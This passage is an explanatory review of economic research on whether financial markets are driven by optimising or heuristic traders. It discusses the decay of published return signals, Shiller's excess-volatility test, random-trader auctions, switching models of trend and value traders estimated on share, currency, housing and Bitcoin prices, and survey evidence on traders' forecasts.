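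The results of such simulations depend on their design. In *Market Ecologies*, Jackson and Ladley (2013) simulated fundamentalists alongside many trend followers and contrarians, who bet that a trend will reverse. When the last two groups saw prices only up to the previous period, trend followers made money at the expense of contrarians. When they could also react to the current price, contrarians did better than trend followers, and profits and losses were much smaller. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, Zhang (2026) presents a toy model that always settles at 37.5% rational traders for one choice of settings, but only because Zhang assumes that each type does better when the other is common.

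Lo's hypothesis is harder to test than any of these models. In the Nautilus interview *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin*, he calls the efficient markets hypothesis a special case of his own that holds when the environment is stable and selection has had long enough to work. An efficient market therefore fits his hypothesis, and an inefficient one can be explained by recent change. Lo's own evidence was the correlation between successive monthly returns on American shares, measured over five years at a time since 1871. It rose and fell instead of declining steadily, and the market was harder to predict in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s. But a correlation estimated from 60 months has a standard error of about 0.13, so some of these swings must be due to chance.

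The hypothesis implies that a simple, well-known and cheap trading rule should not stay equally profitable for decades in a stable market full of competitors. It also implies that a strategy's return should depend on how much money follows it. Researchers can test these predictions if they define what counts as a stable market before they look at the returns.

### What happens to published signals

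Academic journals regularly publish signals that would have predicted share returns, which lets researchers check what happens once traders know about them. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff took 97 such signals and measured the return from buying the American shares each one favoured and selling short those it did not. The average return was about 0.58% a month over the years the original studies covered. It was 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

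The first drop, of 26%, suggests that the patterns the original researchers found were partly due to chance. McLean and Pontiff treat this figure as the most that luck could explain, because some traders may have heard of the results before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned from the publications. Profits fell less among shares that were risky or expensive to trade, which is consistent with Shleifer and Vishny's argument.

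Later studies agree that luck explains only a modest part of the original returns. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only striking results, accounts for about 12% of them. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 signals in 39 countries and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Perhaps the funds that trade on academic research were concentrated there, but the American decline may also have had other causes, such as cheaper trading.

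If the returns had been purely a reward for bearing risk, publishing them should not have reduced them. The decline is therefore evidence that at least some of the signals were errors in prices, and that traders responded. We cannot infer how they responded, because three different kinds of trader would all have reduced the profit. Muth's optimisers would exploit a newly published error until it was no longer profitable, rational learners would treat the article as new data, and traders who copy successful rules would adopt the signal because it had made money.

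### A test of selection and adaptation

Tracking which traders survive would not settle the question. Suppose a researcher had thirty years of wealth records for every household in a country, and some households overestimated the stock market's yearly return by 2 percentage points. Their relative wealth would typically fall by 14%, but luck alone could easily multiply or divide it by 1.7. Adding more households would not help, because the optimists would all be making the same bet and their luck would not average out.

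Choices between individual shares would be more informative, because investors' errors are less alike there. A researcher could collect forecasts for each share, then separate the growth in good and bad forecasters' wealth into investment returns, new savings and money brought in by newcomers. Friedman's argument would gain support if the good forecasters steadily gained wealth from the bad ones, but would be weakened if savings and newcomers replaced whatever the bad forecasters lost.

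An experiment with trading signals could distinguish optimisers from adapters. A research group that had discovered 200 new signals could publish half of them, chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. Luck in the original data and any general fall in trading costs would affect both halves alike on average, so the difference between their later returns would measure the effect of publication. Traders who optimise should stop adding money once the profit just covers costs and risk, whereas those who chase returns are more likely to keep buying until the strategy loses money, and then leave.

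The group could also publish rules that had made large profits, along with clear proof that the profits came from chance. Optimising traders would ignore those rules, and so would rational learners who had read the proof. If people still put money into the rules, they would be choosing them by past success alone.

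## Can price data tell heuristic traders from optimising ones?

Prices are the only evidence on traders that covers almost every market, in some cases for more than two centuries. Inferring traders' reasoning from prices is difficult because a price depends both on what traders expect and on how much they mind risk.

### Two beliefs, one price

Suppose next year will be either good or bad, and the interest rate is zero. A claim that pays $1 only in a bad year costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 only in a good year costs 40 cents.

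Cautious investors might pay these prices even if they think good and bad years are equally likely. An extra dollar would have to be worth 1.2 times as much to them as usual in a bad year, when they are poorer, and 0.8 times as much in a good year, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Pessimistic investors who ignored risk would pay the same prices if they thought a bad year had a probability of 0.6.

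Every other asset is a combination of these two claims. A share worth 50 in a bad year and 100 in a good one costs 50 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4, or 70, whether the investors are cautious or gloomy. The same goes for any bond, option or insurance policy. In general,

price = sum over all states of (believed probability × weight on money in that state × payoff)

so someone who sees only prices can work out the product of the probability and the weight, but not either one separately.

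Returns do not show whether investors are cautious or gloomy. If bad years really come half the time, the share pays 75 on average, a return of 7.1%. Cautious investors expect this return as their reward for bearing risk. Gloomy investors expect only to break even, and they make the same mistake every year.

An economist can break the tie by asking investors what they believe, or by limiting how far the weights may plausibly differ. In the example, a dollar must be worth 1.5 times as much in a bad year as in a good one. In the usual model, that ratio equals

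(spending in a good year / spending in a bad year)^γ

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If investors spend 20% less in bad years, γ has to be about 1.8, which is unremarkable. If they spend only 4% less, γ has to be about 10. Someone that cautious would give up 4.4% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss for 10% of it. Few people would, so gloomy beliefs would be the likelier explanation. But economists disagree about how much risk aversion is plausible, and shareholders' spending may fall more in bad years than a whole country's does.

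### The joint-hypothesis problem

Eugene Fama, who did much to develop the theory of efficient markets, called the general difficulty a joint-hypothesis problem. Nobody can test whether prices are right without a theory of what investors should earn for the risks they take, so when the test fails, either the prices or the theory may be wrong.

The problem can also hide pricing errors. Fama and French's measure of fund managers' skill excluded returns from holding small companies and cheap shares. That is fair if such shares earn more because they are risky. But if they earn more because heuristic traders undervalue them, the measure left out the skill of managers who spotted the error.

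Prices alone can prove a mistake when two assets with the same payoffs have different prices, since no combination of beliefs and weights can produce that. In March 2000 the American company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised to give its own shareholders the rest, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so the promised shares alone were worth more than $140, yet a 3Com share, which also included a claim on the rest of the company, closed at about $82. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found that traders could not easily correct the prices because Palm shares were hard to borrow and sell short. Such cases are rare, and they show that some buyers were careless but not which rules they followed.

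### Do share prices move too much?

In 1981 Shiller asked whether share prices move more than good forecasts of dividends would. For each year from 1871, he worked out what American shares would have been worth to someone who knew all the later dividends. If investors forecast well, then

hindsight value = price + forecast error

and the error is unrelated to the price, because otherwise investors could have used the price to improve their forecasts. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the hindsight value should vary more than the price.

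Suppose the hindsight value is 50 or 70 with equal probability, and investors get a clue that is right 80% of the time. They pay 66 after a good clue and 54 after a bad one. The variance of the hindsight value, 100, is the sum of the variance of the price, 36, and the variance of the error, 64, so the price varies less than the hindsight value. Shiller found the opposite in the real market, where prices were five to thirteen times too volatile.

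Terry Marsh and Robert Merton objected in 1986 that managers smooth dividends. This makes the hindsight value look steadier than it should over a limited number of years, so even correctly priced shares could fail the test. Later tests using the ratio of dividends to prices addressed much of this objection and still found excess volatility.

The more lasting reply to Shiller is that he discounted all dividends at a constant rate. In the pricing model, a fall in the discount rate from 5% to 4% raises the price from 60 to 75, so changes in the return that investors require could move prices a great deal while dividends stayed the same. Shiller answered that the rate would have to vary much more than interest rates actually did. But the required return also includes a reward for risk, which nobody can observe. If investors sometimes accept low returns, high prices should precede low returns,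 and they do. Low returns would also follow high prices if investors were sometimes too optimistic, so this pattern does not settle the question, just as the 7.1% return in the two-state example did not.

Excess volatility can arise in other ways too. *Sentiment and speculation in a market with heterogeneous beliefs* (Martin and Papadimitriou, 2022) models risk-averse investors who disagree. Those who turn out to be right, through luck or judgement, get rich, so the market becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. The same happened on a small scale in the coin market of Fay and Gus. One toss that lands heads enriches Gus, who overestimates the chance of heads, and raises the price of the claim on heads from 55 to 55.5 cents, although the coin has not changed. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) even derives excess volatility from risk-neutral investors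 who learn rationally.

Some researchers study price jumps instead. According to *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026), a large fraction of big price moves have no identifiable public news behind them, and traders with private information have a strong incentive to avoid causing jumps. This casts doubt on the view that prices change because discount rates do, since it is hard to see why investors would suddenly demand a different return without news. The finding is weaker evidence for any particular heuristic, because a large order from one fund in need of cash could also move the price.

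### Markets full of random traders

A market can allocate goods well even if its traders do not reason well, as Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993. They filled a laboratory-style auction with computer programs that chose their bids and offers at random. The only restriction was a budget limit, which stopped buyers from bidding more than a unit was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. These markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders.

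Suppose three buyers value a unit at 120, 100 and 60, and three sellers have costs of 40, 70 and 110. The most valuable trades match the buyers at 120 and 100 with the sellers at 40 and 70, for a total gain of 110. The main risk to this total is that the buyer at 60 buys from the seller at 40. If buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 200, a bid from that buyer is high enough to meet an ask from that seller about 2% of the time, compared with nearly 17% for a bid from the buyer at 120. The traders with the most to gain are therefore the most likely to trade, even though none of them is trying to make a profit.

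Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random trading programs reach the competitive price only in certain markets, chiefly those where supply and demand are roughly mirror images of each other. For example, suppose there are plenty of sellers, each with a cost of 50. Competition should bring the price down to 50, but random sellers never ask less than 50 and usually ask more. If a buyer who values the unit at 150 trades with one of them, and either is equally likely to name the price first, their trading price averages 100. Cliff and Bruten then gave the programs a simple rule for raising or lowering their profit margins in response to recent bids and offers, and prices moved to the competitive level. So prices near that level in such a market are evidence of some adaptation, but a very simple kind is enough to produce them.

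In 2005, J. Doyne Farmer, Paolo Patelli and Ilija Zovko tested a model of random trading on data for 11 shares on the London Stock Exchange. Orders in the model arrive and disappear at random, at average rates taken from each share's data. The model accounted for 96% of the variance between shares in the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76% of the variance in the price diffusion rate, a measure of volatility. However, the model takes the order rates as given, and the traders whose decisions produce those rates may think hard about when to place and cancel orders.

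Gode and Sunder's experiments, like Vernon Smith's in 1962, also gave buyers no reason to forecast a price, which is the difficult part of trading shares.

### Fitting forecasting rules to share prices

No single pattern in prices shows whether traders optimise or use heuristics, so some economists estimate complete models and compare how well they fit. In *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Stock Prices*, Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan fitted a version of Brock and Hommes's switching model to annual American share prices from 1871 to 2003, calculating fundamental value from dividends. All traders in their model know this value but disagree about how long a gap between price and value will last.

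In these estimates, one group forecasts that the gap between price and value will be about 0.76 times the last gap it has seen, so it expects the price to return to value. The other forecasts about 1.14 times the last gap, so it expects the mispricing to grow. Before the 1990s the second group dominated only occasionally. In the late 1990s it stayed dominant for years, while prices rose far above the value implied by dividends.

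The estimated intensity of choice was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Di Francesco and Hommes (2024), in *Sentiment-Driven Speculation in Financial Markets with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, explain why such estimates are so often imprecise. If the better rule is ahead by 0.5 in the model's units, an intensity of 10 puts 99.3% of traders on it and an intensity of 30 puts practically all of them on it. Prices are almost the same in both cases, so it is hard to distinguish the two intensities using price data. Di Francesco and Hommes also generated artificial prices from their model with an intensity of 7. They estimated it at 6.8 (standard error 1.0) with a little noise and 8.9 (standard error 1.3) with more, so the estimate is rough even when the model is exactly right.

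An imprecise estimate of the switching intensity does not prove that traders never switch. But if the intensity is zero, the price depends only on the average of the two rules, so price data cannot identify them separately. A market split evenly between forecasts of 1.2 and 0.6 times the gap would have the same prices as one where everybody forecasts 0.9 times the gap.

Even clear signs of switching do not establish the cause. The switching model is closely related to models statisticians have long used, in which a series returns to its average quickly at some times and slowly at others. Prices may show that mispricing sometimes shrinks and sometimes grows, but the claim that this happens because traders change their forecasting rules comes from the theory.

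Hommes and in 't Veld (2017), in *Booms, busts and behavioural heterogeneity in stock prices*, addressed the most obvious rival explanation, that the reward for risk changes over time. They measured mispricing against a constant discount rate and against Campbell and Cochrane's model, in which that reward varies with consumption. They still found two groups with different forecasts, and estimated that switching between them strongly amplified the technology bubble of the late 1990s and the crisis of 2008. This improves on earlier tests, but by Fama's argument it counts against only one theory of risk, not every theory in which traders optimise.

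### The same model in eight markets

ter Ellen, Hommes and Zwinkels (2021), in *Comparing behavioural heterogeneity across asset classes*, estimated one switching model on eight American price series from 1960 to 2015, or as much of that period as the data allowed. They needed a fundamental value for every series, including gold, which pays no dividend, so they used the average price over the past five years. At the 10% significance level, they found two different forecasting rules in seven of the eight series. The exception was the S&P 500. They concluded that traders differ in every asset class except shares, although they did find different rules for the Nasdaq index.

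That conclusion depends heavily on the model's setup. The table shows whether the test found two different rules when one feature of the model changed at a time.

| Series | Quarterly data | Monthly data | Value from outside data | One year of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nasdaq | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yen | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
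| Gold | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Oil | Yes | No | – | No |
| Consumer prices | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| House prices | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

For the column headed "Value from outside data", they calculated fundamental value from dividends for shares, rents for houses and relative price levels for currencies. With this measure they found two rules in the S&P 500 after all, but not in the Nasdaq. The last column assumes that traders judge each rule by its errors over the past year instead of the past quarter. The estimates of the intensity of choice vary even more. For the yen, the estimate was 31 with quarterly data, 778 with monthly data and 0.5 when they allowed for interest rates.

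The five-year average is a questionable stand-in for fundamental value. If a price rises by 2% every quarter because its true value does, it is always about 20% above its five-year average, and the model treats it as overpriced. The consumer price index was above its average throughout the period. It also can't be bought, so the evidence of two rules there concerns people's inflation forecasts, not their trading.

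House prices are the exception to this instability. Two groups appeared in every version of the model, with an intensity of choice of about 2 in most of them. In the main version, one group expects a gap between price and value to shrink by a third, and the other expects it to grow by 41%. With equal numbers in each group the gap grows, so the market is unstable even near fundamental value. Ter Ellen and her colleagues link this to the difficulty of correcting house prices, because houses are expensive to trade, hard to compare and almost impossible to sell short. The best price evidence for heuristics therefore comes from a market where Muth's argument, that someone will profit from the error until it disappears, is weakest.

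### Trend and value over two centuries

Recent estimates rely less on outside measures of value. Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model*, used monthly prices of share indices, bonds, commodities and currencies, the longest of which starts in 1791. Their model, named after the economist Carl Chiarella, has three groups of traders. Value traders buy when the price is below fundamental value, trend followers buy when it has been rising faster than its long-run growth, and noise traders buy and sell for all other reasons. Each month,

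price change = κ × (value − price) + trend followers' effect + long-run growth + noise

The value traders pull the price back slowly. Kurth and colleagues estimate that 1/κ is typically between two and five years. If it is 40 months, the traders close only half a percentage point of a 20% gap in the first month, which is easy to miss when prices ordinarily move several times as much in a month.

Fundamental value is not observed in this model, so Kurth and colleagues estimated it with a Kalman filter, which infers a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. They found that the random shocks to prices were about four times as large as the shocks to value for share indices, and about fourteen times as large for bonds, whose value hardly moves. The large ratio comes mostly from the noise traders. Trend followers add little to monthly volatility, but they help push prices away from value for long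 periods.

Kurth and colleagues' own analysis shows that their results depend heavily on an assumption about growth in value. If that growth can take any path, it can equal the price change every month, and the model then fits perfectly with no trend followers or noise and with price always equal to value. They rule this out by requiring growth to change smoothly, along a curve with about one bend per decade. They argue that this is reasonable because returns show trends and reversals that should not exist if value drove every move, and because the results changed little when they made the curve more or less flexible. They also found that the size of the shocks to value is much harder to estimate than the size of the noise, and the ratio depends on both.

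Noise trading is also hard to tell from a change in the return investors demand for risk. If investors suddenly demand a higher return, and that demand fades over three or four years, the price falls and then recovers although dividends have not changed. In this model the episode looks like noise trading that value traders slowly correct. An economist who believes in optimising traders can therefore accept the estimates and interpret the noise as changes in the return demanded for risk.

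Kurth and colleagues put more weight on the distribution of the gaps between price and value. If prices are usually close to value, gaps near zero should be the most common. In some markets the distribution instead had two peaks, one on each side of zero, so prices were more often somewhat too high or too low than close to value. On actual prices, their test found clear evidence of two peaks in six of 27 series, including the British, Australian and Japanese share indices. In much longer histories simulated from the fitted model, it found two peaks for all seven share indices. Simulation is useful because the test often misses two peaks in short records, but the simulated histories cannot be more reliable than the model that produced them. A related paper, *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model* (2025), derives mathematically how often prices in such a market would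 be at each distance from value.

### An asset with no dividends

Di Francesco and Hommes tried to avoid the problem of discount rates by studying Bitcoin. It pays no dividend and never will, so they argue that no discount rate can explain why its price is above zero. Someone who believes that traders optimise could say that the price is a rational bubble, or that people value Bitcoin's usefulness, for instance in evading tax. Di Francesco and Hommes reply that rational traders would expect the bubble to collapse, and that usefulness could explain the price only if it were almost as volatile.

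Di Francesco and Hommes model a market in which some traders extrapolate the price and others follow the public mood. They measured that mood from more than ten million Twitter posts made between November 2019 and December 2022. A third group consists either of fundamentalists, who expect the price to be zero, or of fully rational traders, who forecast it correctly because they know what the others will do. They found support in the Bitcoin data for traders switching between strategies.

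Their model also shows why an economist could easily miss rational traders in price data. Suppose the interest rate is 1%, mood followers always forecast a price of 1, and an equal number of extrapolators forecast 1.3 times the last price. With only these two groups, the price settles at 1.39. Adding an equally large group of fundamentalists lowers it to 0.58, much closer to its fundamental value. Adding fully rational traders instead lowers it only to 1.37, even though a third of the market then has perfect foresight, because traders who expect a steady price to stay where it is have little effect on it.

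Di Francesco and Hommes estimated their model using the difference between Bitcoin's price and its average over the previous 40 days. The estimates therefore describe how the price moves around its recent level. They cannot show that the level itself was wrong, so they don't establish that any positive price must be a mistake.

### Too many rules to choose from

Moll's warning about a wilderness of alternatives to rational expectations is old, and economists usually credit the image to Christopher Sims. In *Heterogeneous beliefs and asset price dynamics*, ter Ellen and Verschoor (2017) accept much of the warning. Like Hommes, they note that there is one way to be rational and many ways not to be, and they add that this freedom helps explain why the models fit so well. A researcher has to choose the rules, the measure of value, the length of traders' memory, the frequency of the data and the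 way traders compare rules. Two options for each would give 32 models, and one of them may fit by luck.

The claim that there is only one way to be rational is true of forecasts but not of attitudes to risk. In the two-state example, an economist who insists on correct probabilities can still choose how much traders value money in bad years. Models with optimising traders explain high prices by consumption habits, worries about distant growth or fear of rare disasters, and economists chose these explanations partly because they fit the prices. Heuristic models can be adjusted more freely, but the difference is smaller than their critics suggest.

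Freedom to choose a model's settings does the most harm when the data are easy to match. In 2012 Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff simulated several models of fundamentalists and trend followers, in which one group's orders are more erratic than the other's. They chose the settings that brought the simulated returns closest to real ones in volatility, fat tails and volatility clustering. The best model matched these statistics well and included a strong tendency to follow the crowd. Comparing models on the same statistics is a better test than showing that a simulation looks realistic. But a model with no traders, which switches at random between calm and volatile days, can also produce fat tails, so a good match does not establish that traders follow the crowd.

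Some attempts fail even at this. According to Ter Ellen and Verschoor, Henrik Amilon found in 2008 that such models generally fitted the S&P 500 poorly and did not reproduce all the usual patterns. In an early study of the Canadian dollar, Robert Vigfusson found that volatility was a more important difference between the two states of the market than the exact rules he gave the traders. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, add that researchers have long confused calibration, which means choosing settings so that a model matches known facts, with validation, which means checking whether it is right about something else.

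Defenders reply that their models have become simpler and have passed tests on new data. Ter Ellen and Verschoor credit Boswijk and colleagues with a method that needs fewer parameters than earlier ones, in which the market jumped between states at random. The two-rule model has one parameter for each rule and one for the intensity of choice. A model of this kind forecast oil prices on new data better than either a standard statistical model or the assumption that the price will not change. Roy Kouwenberg and Remco Zwinkels's model of American house prices, which derives fundamental value from rents, predicted the fall that began in 2006.

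These forecasts show that the models do more than fit old data, but not that traders use heuristics. House prices tend to keep moving in the same direction for years, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat. A model in which the reward for risk rises and falls slowly would also predict that very high prices will come down. Ter Ellen and Verschoor acknowledge that hardly anyone has compared the forecasts of switching models with those of models based on limited attention, differing preferences or obstacles to trading.

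### Putting prices and beliefs together

Currency markets show what economists can learn by combining prices with surveys of traders' beliefs. In a forward contract, two parties agree today on the rate at which they will exchange currencies later. Forward rates are biased predictors of later exchange rates. Suppose the forward rate for a euro is $1.10 but the euro is later worth $1.06 on average. From prices alone, economists can see only the gap of 4 cents. If a survey shows that traders expected $1.08, then 2 cents are a reward for risk and 2 cents are a forecasting error. Drawing on studies that split the gap this way, Ter Ellen and Verschoor conclude that both parts are real.

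Surveys also show which rules traders say they use. About 90% of foreign-exchange dealers in London told Mark Taylor and Helen Allen that they used technical analysis, the study of past prices, in some form. Lukas Menkhoff found that 87% of fund managers in five countries used it too, but only about a fifth considered it more important than studying fundamentals. A trader who uses technical analysis may still be optimising if past prices help to predict later ones.

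In 2013 ter Ellen, Verschoor and Zwinkels fitted a switching model to professional forecasts of exchange rates, so they did not have to infer beliefs from prices. Three rules described the forecasts well. Forecasters using the first expected recent movements to continue, those using the second expected the rate to return to a level based on prices in the two countries, and those using the third relied on the difference between the countries' interest rates. Forecasters shifted between the rules according to how well each had recently done. David Goldbaum and Zwinkels, who also fitted rules to forecasts, found instead that the forecasters who relied on past prices expected movements to reverse. So even direct evidence on beliefs has not settled which rules people follow.

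The clearest pattern is that forecasters tend to expect trends to continue over the next month but prices to return to value over the next year. This makes sense if markets behave as Kurth and colleagues describe, with trends over shorter periods and reversals over longer ones. Yet several studies found that professional forecasts were biased and neglected freely available public information, such as past interest-rate movements.
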